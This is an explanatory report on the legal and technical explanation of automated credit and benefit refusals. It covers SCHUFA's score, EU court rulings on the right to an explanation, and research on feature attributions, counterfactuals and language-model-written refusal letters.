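The complaints that vzbv collected suggest that this can be difficult. One man wanted to correct the length of time at his address, which can be worth up to 94 points. He said that SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for and supplied an official certificate, and that it didn't tell him where it got its date. Another wrote in early April to request information and a correction, and had received no reply by early May.

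### What the lender does with the score

Consumers can now see the same score as companies that have switched to the new one, which SCHUFA says is possible "for the first time". About a quarter of the companies that bought the old industry scores now use the new one, including eight of the 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expects half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. The transition runs until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval, so Lena's bank may still be using an older score that she can't recalculate.

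Companies can also buy information that isn't part of the published score. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA offers banks a separate mortgage score with different features and weights. Business customers can get further details from a pool of up to 40, such as how many loans a person already has. Rhein-Zeitung's *Berechnung zu Kreditwürdigkeit* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the resulting criticism.

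IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary that had welcomed the new score, accepts that a bank must assess a €500,000 mortgage differently from a €5,000 consumer loan. It objects that SCHUFA advertised full transparency while offering tools that consumers couldn't see. The mortgage score also bears on Rudin's premise. If banks pay for it, they presumably expect it to predict mortgage defaults better than the twelve criteria do, so they may be using a less visible model to recover some of the accuracy that the readable score gives up.

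Even a bank that has switched entirely to the new score can also consider income, occupation and its own scoring system, and it sets its own threshold. So SCHUFA says it can't tell people which score will get them a contract. If a bank refuses Lena, she can account for all 709 points but still not know whether 720 would have been enough, or whether the bank refused her because of her income.

Since November 20, 2026, German law has required SCHUFA to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*). Lena could already read that from the table. The duty would help her more if it also applied to the scores she can't see. The vzbv asks whether the new rules will reliably cover every external score and how consumers will learn what effect a score had on their application.

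People have had to go to court for information about their old SCHUFA scores. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that consumers are entitled to this information when the score puts a contract at risk, according to taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026). The EU's highest court had already ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

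## A refused phone contract: the EU right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused to give a woman, known in the court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment from the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her finances as too weak. CK's efforts to find out why led to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading judgment on what companies in the EU must explain about automated decisions. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court.)

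The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is vaguer than US law, which requires lenders to give their principal reasons. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. Before the judgment, it was unclear whether a ranked list of feature attributions would be enough or whether a company had to disclose its formula.

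### What the company told CK

The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it supplied also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Vienna administrative court that later took up the case thought the information was highly likely to be false (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

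Even a true statement about equal weights would have explained very little. Suppose a score adds up three factors, each worth 0 to 10 points. One person gets 2, 9 and 9, and another gets 9, 9 and 2. Both score 20 with equal weights, but the first person lost points mainly on the first factor and the second on the third.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain itself. The company appealed, arguing that its method was a trade secret, but in October 2019 a federal court found that it had violated the GDPR. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused CK's request to do so. The city said the company had already provided enough information, although the company had provided nothing new since the ruling.

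CK then went to the Vienna court. Under Austrian law, an enforcement order must leave no doubt about what the company has to do, and the court can fine the company daily until it complies. "Meaningful information" was far too vague for such an order, so the court asked a university professor to say what the phrase meant in CK's case.

The expert wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, a simple formula that produced CK's score, and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to show where the next higher and lower values began. If age was a factor, for instance, CK would learn her age band and how many points the neighboring bands received.

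A company could invent a formula that happened to produce CK's score, so the expert also proposed a check. The company would list at least 100 other people it had scored by the same rule in the months before and after, and show how the formula produced their scores too. Alternatively, the court could pick at least 25 of them for the company to document. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the company's computer systems.

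The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this. It also asked what makes information "meaningful", whether CK had to be able to check that it was true, and what should happen when the necessary information included trade secrets or other people's data.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch word suggests that the information should be useful, the Romanian word that it should be relevant, and the German and English words that it should be valuable and easy to understand. The court decided that these meanings complement one another, so a company can't choose the least demanding one.

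Article 22 of the GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision, contest it, and have a human intervene. The court said people can hardly do this if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right because, as Górski notes, it explicitly mentions an explanation only in its introductory recitals.

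Even if its model is complicated, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used.

For the same reason, a company can't satisfy the duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the computation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Simple formulas can still be useful. The Vienna expert had asked for one with CK's own values, and a published points table like SCHUFA's new one is much easier to follow than the code of a neural network.

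The court also suggested that, for credit profiles like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and shares some of the same difficulties in deciding which changes to consider. The court did not make this approach compulsory.

Another part of Article 15 gives CK the right to check whether the company holds correct data about her. If the company sent the phone company a different profile from the one it showed her, she is entitled to see the one it sent. The company must also explain how it arrived at that profile and why the two differ.

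The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information when this would endanger a trade secret. A company that considers some of the information protected, either as a trade secret or as other people's data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's 100-person check, but its procedure would allow something similar, because a court could examine the other people's scores without showing them to CK.

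The case then went back to the court in Vienna, which still had to turn this standard into an order that the city could enforce. Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian Datenschutzbehörde (2025), where CK had first complained, wrote to the credit agencies' trade association about what the ruling meant for them.

### Which decisions the right covers

CK's phone company made the decision, but Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score. The GDPR right applies only to decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A credit bureau could therefore argue that it had made no decision, while the phone company could say that it didn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

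The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. In that case, the bureau must provide the explanation. Article 22 also forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

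The Austrian authority applied this ruling to the credit bureau KSV1870 in September 2025, after complaints initiated by the privacy organization noyb. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority prohibited the bureau from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without consent. In the decision, published by noyb (2025), the authority also found that the bureau had not given the complainant meaningful information about the logic involved.

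The right does not apply merely because a credit check could lead to a refusal. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, ruled on a case in which a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court had found him entitled to an explanation because such a check could lead the company's software to refuse payment by installments or invoice. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed because the lower court had not established that any specific decision about him had been made, or what effect it had.

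This is a reasonable reading of a right to have a decision explained, but it can leave people in an awkward position, because a customer who sees only "prepayment" at the checkout may not know whether a score removed the other options. The seller and the bureau do know. In a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the state's legal database, a Bavarian court took the same approach as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof. It held that a bureau does not have to explain its scoring logic unless there is an automated decision, and added that the bureau could keep its algorithm secret.

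A second Austrian ruling from the same day in June 2026 concerned the general statistics a credit bureau uses in its scores. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that a man had asked for the statistical values linked to his age and place of residence. The court held that these values are not his personal data, so the general right to see one's data doesn't cover them. It left open whether a bureau must disclose them as part of the logic behind a score.

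That open question matters for attributions. If a bureau tells someone that their address counted against them, the address is their own data, but the reason it counted may be a statistic about everyone who lives nearby. Without seeing that statistic, the person would find it hard to object that it is out of date or has little to do with them.

### What courts have ordered companies to disclose

Some courts before 2025 accepted general information. Górski cites a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam court of appeal in a case brought by ride-hailing drivers, which he reads as requiring a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors across all cases. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. The adviser to the CJEU in the SCHUFA case had wanted both the overall weights and the reasons for the individual result.

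Overall weights, like the "equal weighting" that CK heard about, don't show what decided a particular case. Górski points out that a model may give income half of the weight in general while credit history decides one person's result. A company that disclosed only the overall weights would now struggle to satisfy the CJEU, because the right covers the result in the person's own case.

German courts have since asked for more individual detail. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held that a credit bureau must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight. It did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold this information.

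The administrative court in Wiesbaden issued the most detailed order in November 2025, in the dispute that had led to the SCHUFA judgment. A woman had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018, and SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96 percent. Although she had no negative entries in her record, the bank classed this score as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan.

PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA must rank the factors in her score from most to least influential. This comes close to legally requiring feature attributions. But SCHUFA must also explain how changes to individual items would alter the score, why these kinds of data help to predict repayment, and why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk. It may keep its formulas and statistical comparison groups secret. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz*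 (2026) reports that the court found abstract or general information insufficient. The Wiesbaden court allowed an appeal.

A ranked list could easily miss an important cause in this case. SCHUFA had used a special scorecard for a loan product whose borrowers default more often, and this scorecard gave harsher predictions than the standard one for banks. Suppose a typical applicant would score 97 percent on the standard scorecard and 90 percent on the special one, and the woman scored 86 percent. If the attributions compare her with the typical applicant, they explain only the 4 points between 90 and 86. The 7-point drop from 97 to 90 comes from the choice of scorecard, so the attributions don't assign it to any item in her record.

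SCHUFA's own explanation had the opposite fault. The company told her that borrowers of this product are generally riskier, which explains why the scorecard is harsh but not why she scored badly on it.

### Would a ranked list satisfy the judgment?

The applicant in the income and debt example scored 50, and the lender refuses anyone above 40. Measured against the first reference, debt accounts for 30 points and income for 20. If the lender sent only this list, it would meet some parts of the CJEU's standard much better than others:

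| Part of the standard | What the list contributes | What the lender must add |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure and principles actually applied | How the output divides between the inputs | The reference, the threshold and the penalty for the combination |
| Which personal data the lender used | The inputs that received a share | Any inputs with a share of zero or left off a short list |
| The result of this decision | The 50-point gap from the reference | Why a score of 50 leads to refusal |
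| Concise and intelligible form | A short list | Ordinary words for what the points measure |
| Effect of different data (the court's suggestion) | Nothing reliable | Results from running the model on changed data |

The words "actually applied" rule out some attributions. Some versions of SHAP can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores, and a lender that named such a feature would be describing a procedure it didn't use. LIME describes a simple model that approximates the lender's, so the lender would need evidence that the approximation holds for this applicant. Exact Shapley values computed on the lender's own model against a stated reference are safer.

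Even these can mislead people about which data the lender used, since debt received 0 points when the reference person had the same debt. A lender can fix this by separately listing all the data it used. That is easy with two features, but a lender using the 652 in FinRegLab's complex models would have to describe them in groups to keep the list concise.

The list does worst on the court's suggestion, because a feature's share is not how much the score would fall if the feature changed. An applicant who subtracted income's 20 points from the score would expect a normal income to give 30 points, but the model would give 20. Both figures are below the threshold here, so the mistake would do little harm. If the threshold were 25, the applicant would wrongly conclude that a normal income was not enough.

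The lender could write a better explanation without any attributions:

"We used your income and total debt to estimate the risk that you would not repay. Each affects the estimate, and a low income together with high debt raises it further. We refuse applications with more than 40 points, and yours had 50. You would have had 20 points with a normal income and the same debt, or 10 with low debt and the same income."

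This explanation covers the data, the procedure, the result and the effect of different data in five sentences. It should also say what counts as a normal income and a low debt, which a real lender could give in euros. If the model had hundreds of features, the lender would have to select which ones to mention. It could use attributions to find the few worth mentioning, then run the model again with different values for them to see what the result would have been.

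Any of this would have been an improvement for CK. But she would still have had to trust the company, because a list of attributions can't show that it came from the model that produced her score. The Vienna expert's test on other people's scores could at least have provided some evidence of that.

### Newer rules for credit and for AI

Since November 20, 2026, lenders have also had to comply with national laws based on the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) of the directive gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision.

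Because the directive uses the word "involves", the consumer has a right to an explanation if automated processing played any part in the assessment. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a bank could argue that an employee made the final decision and did not rely heavily on the score. Górski expects the GDPR cases to guide courts in interpreting the directive, since the wording is so similar. CK's phone contract would presumably still come under the GDPR, because the directive covers credit agreements.

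The directive also limits what lenders may consider. Article 18(3) requires an assessment based on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Attributions could help enforce this rule. If an applicant's address came first on the list of attributions, the lender would have to explain why an address is relevant financial information.

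Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on certain *high-risk* AI systems, including those for credit scoring. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company or authority that uses the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026, as the start date, but the European Commission later proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems.

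The date matters less for loans than for other decisions, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, which the directive covers. Article 86 could matter more in hiring, for example, when a manager makes the final choice with the help of an AI system, because the GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions.

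### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul rated ten explanation methods on how well they could support the Act's duties. They first translated each duty into properties an explanation should have. For Article 86, they decided an explanation should name all the features that influenced the output and no others, remain stable when the input changes slightly, be somewhat resistant to manipulation, and be short.

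They then gave each method a mark from 1 to 5 for each property. ChatGPT drafted the marks, and the researchers revised every one of them after reviewing the literature. To get an overall score, they divided the marks by 5, averaged them within three categories (counting resistance to manipulation at half weight), and averaged the three results. Their marks and formula give these scores for Article 86:

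| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same output, and DiCE generates counterfactual explanations. Both score low on stability because two runs can produce different explanations of the same decision. Sovrano and colleagues say the scores can help developers choose promising methods but don't prove that a method complies with the law.

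SHAP's first place depends on its full marks for faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues reserve these marks for exact values and acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful. But exact values can also credit a feature that the model ignores, or one that could not have changed the decision. If SHAP received 3 instead of 5 on both faithfulness properties, its overall score would fall to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues usefully checked the weights of the legal requirements by varying them by up to 0.2, which did not change the rankings, but this did not test the marks.

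LIME's low rank is easier to accept, since it also did poorly on the complex models in the FinRegLab tests.

The choice of properties is a bigger problem than the marks. No property measures whether an explanation tells people how different data would have changed the result, although telling them this is the one concrete suggestion the CJEU made. DiCE is designed to do this but gets no credit for it. The properties also don't cover whether an explanation states the reference, without which a SHAP list is ambiguous. No method in the table could explain the AI system's role in the whole procedure, such as whether an employee looked at the case before the refusal, so the company has to supply that information itself.

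### Is an explanation enough?

Górski thinks better explanation methods would not solve the problem. When a company gives consumers technical explanations they can't use, it complies with the law on paper without achieving what the law is for. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction".

Developers created feature attribution methods to find faults in their own models, and the methods suit people with that training. In studies Górski worked on, lawyers saw texts in which software had highlighted the passages that mattered most to a classification, and they were unsure how to interpret the highlighting. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally use. Someone refused a loan is unlikely to find them easier to understand.

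Górski then borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it to others. Attributions concern how a decision was reached, but a consumer who wants to challenge a refusal needs its justification. Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who relies on an expert witness. Polish judges usually follow the expert, but they can't justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert has decided the case.

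Górski finds support for this in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. On this reading, existing law already requires a justification. Some of the recent rulings also suggest this. The Wiesbaden court wanted to know why certain data help to predict repayment, which no attribution can show.

The best reply is that a justification can be convincing and still be unrelated to the actual decision. A bank could refuse someone because of their address and then write a well-argued letter about their income. Even if the letter's facts were true and its rules valid, the applicant would waste effort contesting the wrong point. The CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" guards against this, and a company can meet it only by finding out what its model did. CK complained that the account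 she had received, though easy to understand, didn't fit the refusal.

Private companies also have less to justify than judges do. A judge may decide only as the law provides, whereas a phone company is generally free to turn down customers on any lawful grounds. It is reasonable to require the company to reveal its grounds so that customers and authorities can check them. Requiring it to show that each refusal was *right* would be a much larger change, and the words "significance" and "effects" seem too weak a basis for it.

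Górski's practical complaint still holds after this reply, because a list of Shapley values is a poor letter to send to a customer. But the reply does mean that a justification can't replace the technical explanation. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation software, with a layer of logical rules to limit errors. Someone would then have to check each letter against what the scoring model did, which would require the attributions or further runs of the model.

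## A housing refusal: a true reason that does not help

A letter can describe a decision accurately without helping the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes an imaginary family applying for public housing in the United States. The family meets the income limit but has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars admission.

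Arunkumar gave the rules and the application to Gemma-4-12B, a small language model from Google, and asked it to explain the refusal. The model wrote that the family's assets exceeded the $100,000 limit and cited the correct regulation, but it didn't mention the home. If the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will still refuse it because of the home.

The explanation is true, and the asset rule did apply. But the family has no recourse, because it cannot get admitted by changing the one fact in the letter.

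### When one correct reason is enough

Arunkumar counts a set of facts as a reason if those facts guarantee a refusal whatever else is in the application, and no smaller part of the set would do so. The family has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. Let $R_1,\dots,R_k$ be all the reasons for a refusal, and let $C$ be the set of features that the letter cites and the applicant may change. Changing the features in $C$ can lead to approval exactly when

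$$C\cap R_i\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every }i$$

The letter has to cite at least one feature from every reason. If it misses a reason completely, that reason will still cause a refusal even if the applicant changes every feature cited. If it includes part of every reason, the uncited features cannot guarantee a refusal on their own, so some change to the cited features must avoid a refusal.

A letter that cites one reason is therefore enough only if that reason shares a feature with every other reason. {Assets} and {home} share no feature, so no letter that cites a single reason can help the family. Suppose instead that a scholarship excludes part-time students who are over 30 or have a job. A 35-year-old part-time student with a job has two reasons against them, {part-time, over 30} and {part-time, job}. A letter that cites only the first can still help, because switching to full-time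 study removes both. The loan applicant whose letter omitted a short credit history and heavy credit use was also in a better position than the family, because correcting either factor would have removed the whole penalty.

Arunkumar doesn't count changing the request itself as recourse. If the government refuses a student one kind of aid, for example, applying for another kind isn't recourse. The condition is also lenient, because it requires only that some change to the cited features would succeed, even if the letter doesn't state what that change is.

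### What twenty language models wrote

Arunkumar turned seven rule systems into programs that decide every case exactly. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid, two control access to documents and code, and two decide which software containers may run. In six of the systems, 95 to 100 percent of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by fixing just one of them. The exception was the system for code, where all the reasons depended on the same role membership.

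Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with one reason and 30 with several from each system, 420 cases in total. Twenty language models wrote explanations under various instructions, and Arunkumar scored 141,750 of them. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. When Arunkumar listed the facts by hand for 200 explanations, the result was the same for 95 percent of them.

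An obvious way to check an explanation is to ask whether it states a reason that the rules actually produced. AUROC measures how well this check identifies useful explanations, meaning those that could lead to approval. It is the chance that the check scores a randomly chosen useful explanation higher than a randomly chosen one that isn't useful, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect check gets 1. On explanations by the 11 smallest models, the check got 0.93 when the refusal had one reason and 0.49 when it had several.

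When a refusal has only one reason, an explanation that states it correctly also tells the applicant what to change. But if the applicant was refused because of both the assets and the home, a letter that names only the assets passes the check just as a letter that names both does. Of 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37 percent would have left the applicant with another refusal.

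Using a language model as the judge works no better if it is asked to rate correctness. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated 84 percent of a sample of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and these ratings scored only 0.62 at picking out the useful explanations. When Arunkumar instead asked it whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request allowed, its ratings scored 0.97. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored only 0.67 on that question, so an agency would have to test its judge before relying on it.

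Stronger models wrote much better explanations. When there were several reasons, the five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave recourse in 92 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 23 to 70 percent for the 11 smallest models. Letting four open models reason before they answered raised their rates from between 40 and 77 percent to between 89 and 99 percent. But every group did worse as the number of reasons grew:

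| Reasons for the refusal | Smallest models | Smallest models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The third column shows the results of adding a one-sentence instruction to name every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Gemma-4-12B, which wrote the housing explanation, improved from 70 to 84 percent. The frontier models had less room to improve and gained at most 5 points. But the small models' explanations became longer, and most of them included a larger share of irrelevant facts.

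Arunkumar asked three small models to tell the applicant exactly what would need to change, but this made almost no difference. Computing the reasons from the rules and giving the models the full list worked far better, and they then gave recourse in 95 percent of cases on average. An agency that decides by written rules can compute the reasons this way, so it has little excuse for leaving a language model to find them.

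When the three models' explanations had to include what should change, 25 to 34 percent of them cited facts that could reverse the decision, but following the advice exactly as written reversed it in only 17 to 21 percent of cases.

Under the housing rules, no advice could reverse 86 percent of the refusals with several reasons, because of facts that the applicant can't change, such as immigration status or a conviction that bars admission permanently. That figure counts every possible combination of facts equally, so the proportion among real applicants could be very different. A helpful letter to someone refused because of such facts would state that no change will get them admitted, but Arunkumar didn't measure whether the models' output includes this.

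### Counterfactual explanations as a remedy

A counterfactual explanation that a program computes from the rules has to describe a situation in which the agency would have admitted the family. Both the assets and the home have to be different in that situation, so the explanation can't contain the mistake in the housing letter.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have been approved with an income of £45,000. They wanted companies to give these explanations for all automated decisions, favorable or not, to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one later without having to learn how the model works. The EU court later suggested something similar in CK's case.

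To find a counterfactual, they search for a record $x'$ that is close to the applicant's record $x$ but gets the desired output $y'$ from the model $f$. The search minimizes

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalizes records whose output is far from the desired one, and the second penalizes records that are far from the applicant's. The program raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. The recommended distance $d$ is the sum of the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies between people. This distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

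Their test shows how much the answer depends on how distance is measured. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then asked what changes would have given one student an average prediction. The student had a college grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. A distance that ignored the different scales of the two features gave a grade average of 8.4, although US grade averages normally stop at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. The recommended distance kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

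Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent of one another. They defend this partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. That is reasonable for errors, since a credit bureau can record the wrong debt but the right income. But the defense doesn't extend to advice, because a person who sets out to change one feature will often change others too.

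### From a changed input to something a person can do

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that both kinds of explanation are useful only if several unstated assumptions hold. For example, a change in a feature must correspond to a clear action, the applicant must be able to change one feature without affecting the others, and the model must stay the same.

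Their main example concerns income and time in the current job. To put numbers on it, suppose a lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income and ten points for every year in the current job, and approves applicants with at least 60 points. Someone who earns $40,000 and has been in the job for 18 months has 55 points. The lender would have approved this person with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job, so both counterfactuals are correct.

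| What the applicant does | Income points | Job points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Takes a new job at $50,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Gets a $2,500 raise after three months | 42.5 | 17.5 | 60 |

The new job brings twice the extra income specified in the first counterfactual, but it leaves the applicant further from approval. The smaller raise is enough because it comes with three more months in the current job. If the letter mentions only income, the applicant has no reason to suspect that changing jobs will hurt their chances.

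The family in the housing case could face a similar problem even if the letter named both facts. Selling the home would remove one reason for the refusal, but the proceeds would presumably count toward the asset limit.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore want lenders to search for the easiest *action* that leads to approval, accounting for everything it would change. They point out that a counterfactual describes the situation an applicant needs to reach, but not how to reach it. Finding such an action is difficult because someone has to know what causes what. A lender can work out that changing jobs resets an applicant's time in the job, but it may not know whether a particular applicant could get a raise.

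Barocas and colleagues stress that lenders also don't know what else matters to the applicant. Advice to stay in a job to get a loan is bad for someone who needs another employer's health insurance. A lender could give better advice if it collected more information about applicants' lives, but that would invade their privacy. If it instead listed many ways to qualify, it would gradually reveal its model. A lender that chooses which way to mention can also pick one that serves its own interests, such as one that leads to a high-interest loan.

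The model may also change while the applicant is following the advice, since lenders regularly retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has changed. A lender would be reluctant to promise this indefinitely, because a recession could turn a sound loan into a bad one. But it could reasonably promise to honor its advice for a few months. Without any promise, the applicant bears all the risk that the model will change.

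Even when the model doesn't change, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct counterfactual. Most people who hear that an income of £45,000 would have been enough will assume that £50,000 would have been too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that such intuitive interpretations can be false for complex models, and proposes adding a card with an interpretation that holds for the specific model.

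### How often a listed reason can reverse a loan refusal

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether the features in a typical US refusal letter give people anything useful to change. They trained models on public credit data and picked the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores for each refused applicant. They then tried every change to each feature except impossible ones, such as becoming younger.

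One dataset covers 5,842 applicants for home equity credit lines. With a logistic regression, 77.3 percent of the SHAP lists and 92.7 percent of the LIME lists contained no feature that could reverse the refusal by itself.

These numbers make the methods look worse than they are, because no single change would have been enough for most of the refused applicants. Changing one feature would have got 41.0 percent of them approved, while 36.8 percent would have needed to change at least two, and 22.2 percent had no route to approval. Among the 41.0 percent, the SHAP list included a suitable feature for just over half, and the LIME list for fewer than one in five. On a larger dataset of 120,268 people, the SHAP list did so for almost three-quarters of the corresponding group. On the home equity data, restricting the lists to features that people can change raised the share to about 72 percent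 for SHAP and 57 percent for LIME.

Some of the changes that worked would not occur to any applicant. One person was using 99 percent of their available credit. A more complex model would have approved them at 66 percent but not at 55 percent, so paying off more debt than necessary would have led to another refusal.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to a feature that lead to approval. In one of their examples, an applicant has three existing loans. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. A letter would list only features with scores above zero.

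This ranking works well for people who need to change one feature, but it would not help the housing family. Changing only the assets or only the home would not get them approved, so both features would score zero and a letter based on the scores would give no reasons. Cheon and colleagues recognize that some people need to change several features together, and suggest warning them about it. For people with no route to approval, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying the developers or regulators. US lenders couldn't withhold the explanation, because the law entitles these applicants to reasons too. The applicants may also need the reasons to find an error in their file.

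### What people do with explanations

Such calculations assume that applicants do what the explanation suggests. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments on what people do in practice. Online participants played career counselors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses that would get the student accepted, and earned a larger bonus the sooner the student could reapply.

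In the first experiment, participants saw either a counterfactual or a list of the skills that had counted most, much like the reasons in a US loan letter. The two led to similar acceptance rates. But in some tasks, following the explanation directly took three semesters, although the timetable allowed a two-semester plan. In those tasks, participants who saw the list found faster plans than those who saw counterfactuals, who mostly focused on getting the student accepted and thought less about how long it would take.

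Also showing how much each skill contributed, as a feature attribution does, brought no significant improvement. Offering two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than the plain list, but the plans were still slower when the timetable was awkward. Participants liked the plain list least in all three experiments, so asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor way to find out which one helps them.

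The result favors simple lists of reasons, but it depends on how the internship decisions worked. The model added up weighted stars, so progress in any skill brought the student closer to acceptance, and a participant who knew the most important skills could look for another way to get the student accepted. The housing rules aren't additive, and the home disqualifies the family no matter how far it reduces its assets.

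Experiments on understanding have had mixed results. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices using an AI model's prediction. They randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with ranges of values. Only the ranges significantly reduced people's errors compared with no explanation. They reduced errors by an estimated 0.164 on the study's scale, compared with 0.123 for exact values and 0.097 for importance scores.

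Röber and colleagues call the ranges clearly superior, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. None of them made people significantly better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house, which is closer to what a refused applicant needs to do before reapplying. People who had seen ranges were more willing to let the AI make the estimate for them. That was sensible in this task, where the AI was usually more accurate, but trusting the AI more does little to help a refused applicant decide what to change.

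*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people in a loan-decision task understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations (p = 0.015). But according to studies summarized in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people tend to consider counterfactuals easier to act on, although one that doesn't fit a person's needs may be worse than a list of features. Software can't easily judge whether a counterfactual fits those needs. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the standard measures of a good counterfactual often didn't match the changes people preferred.

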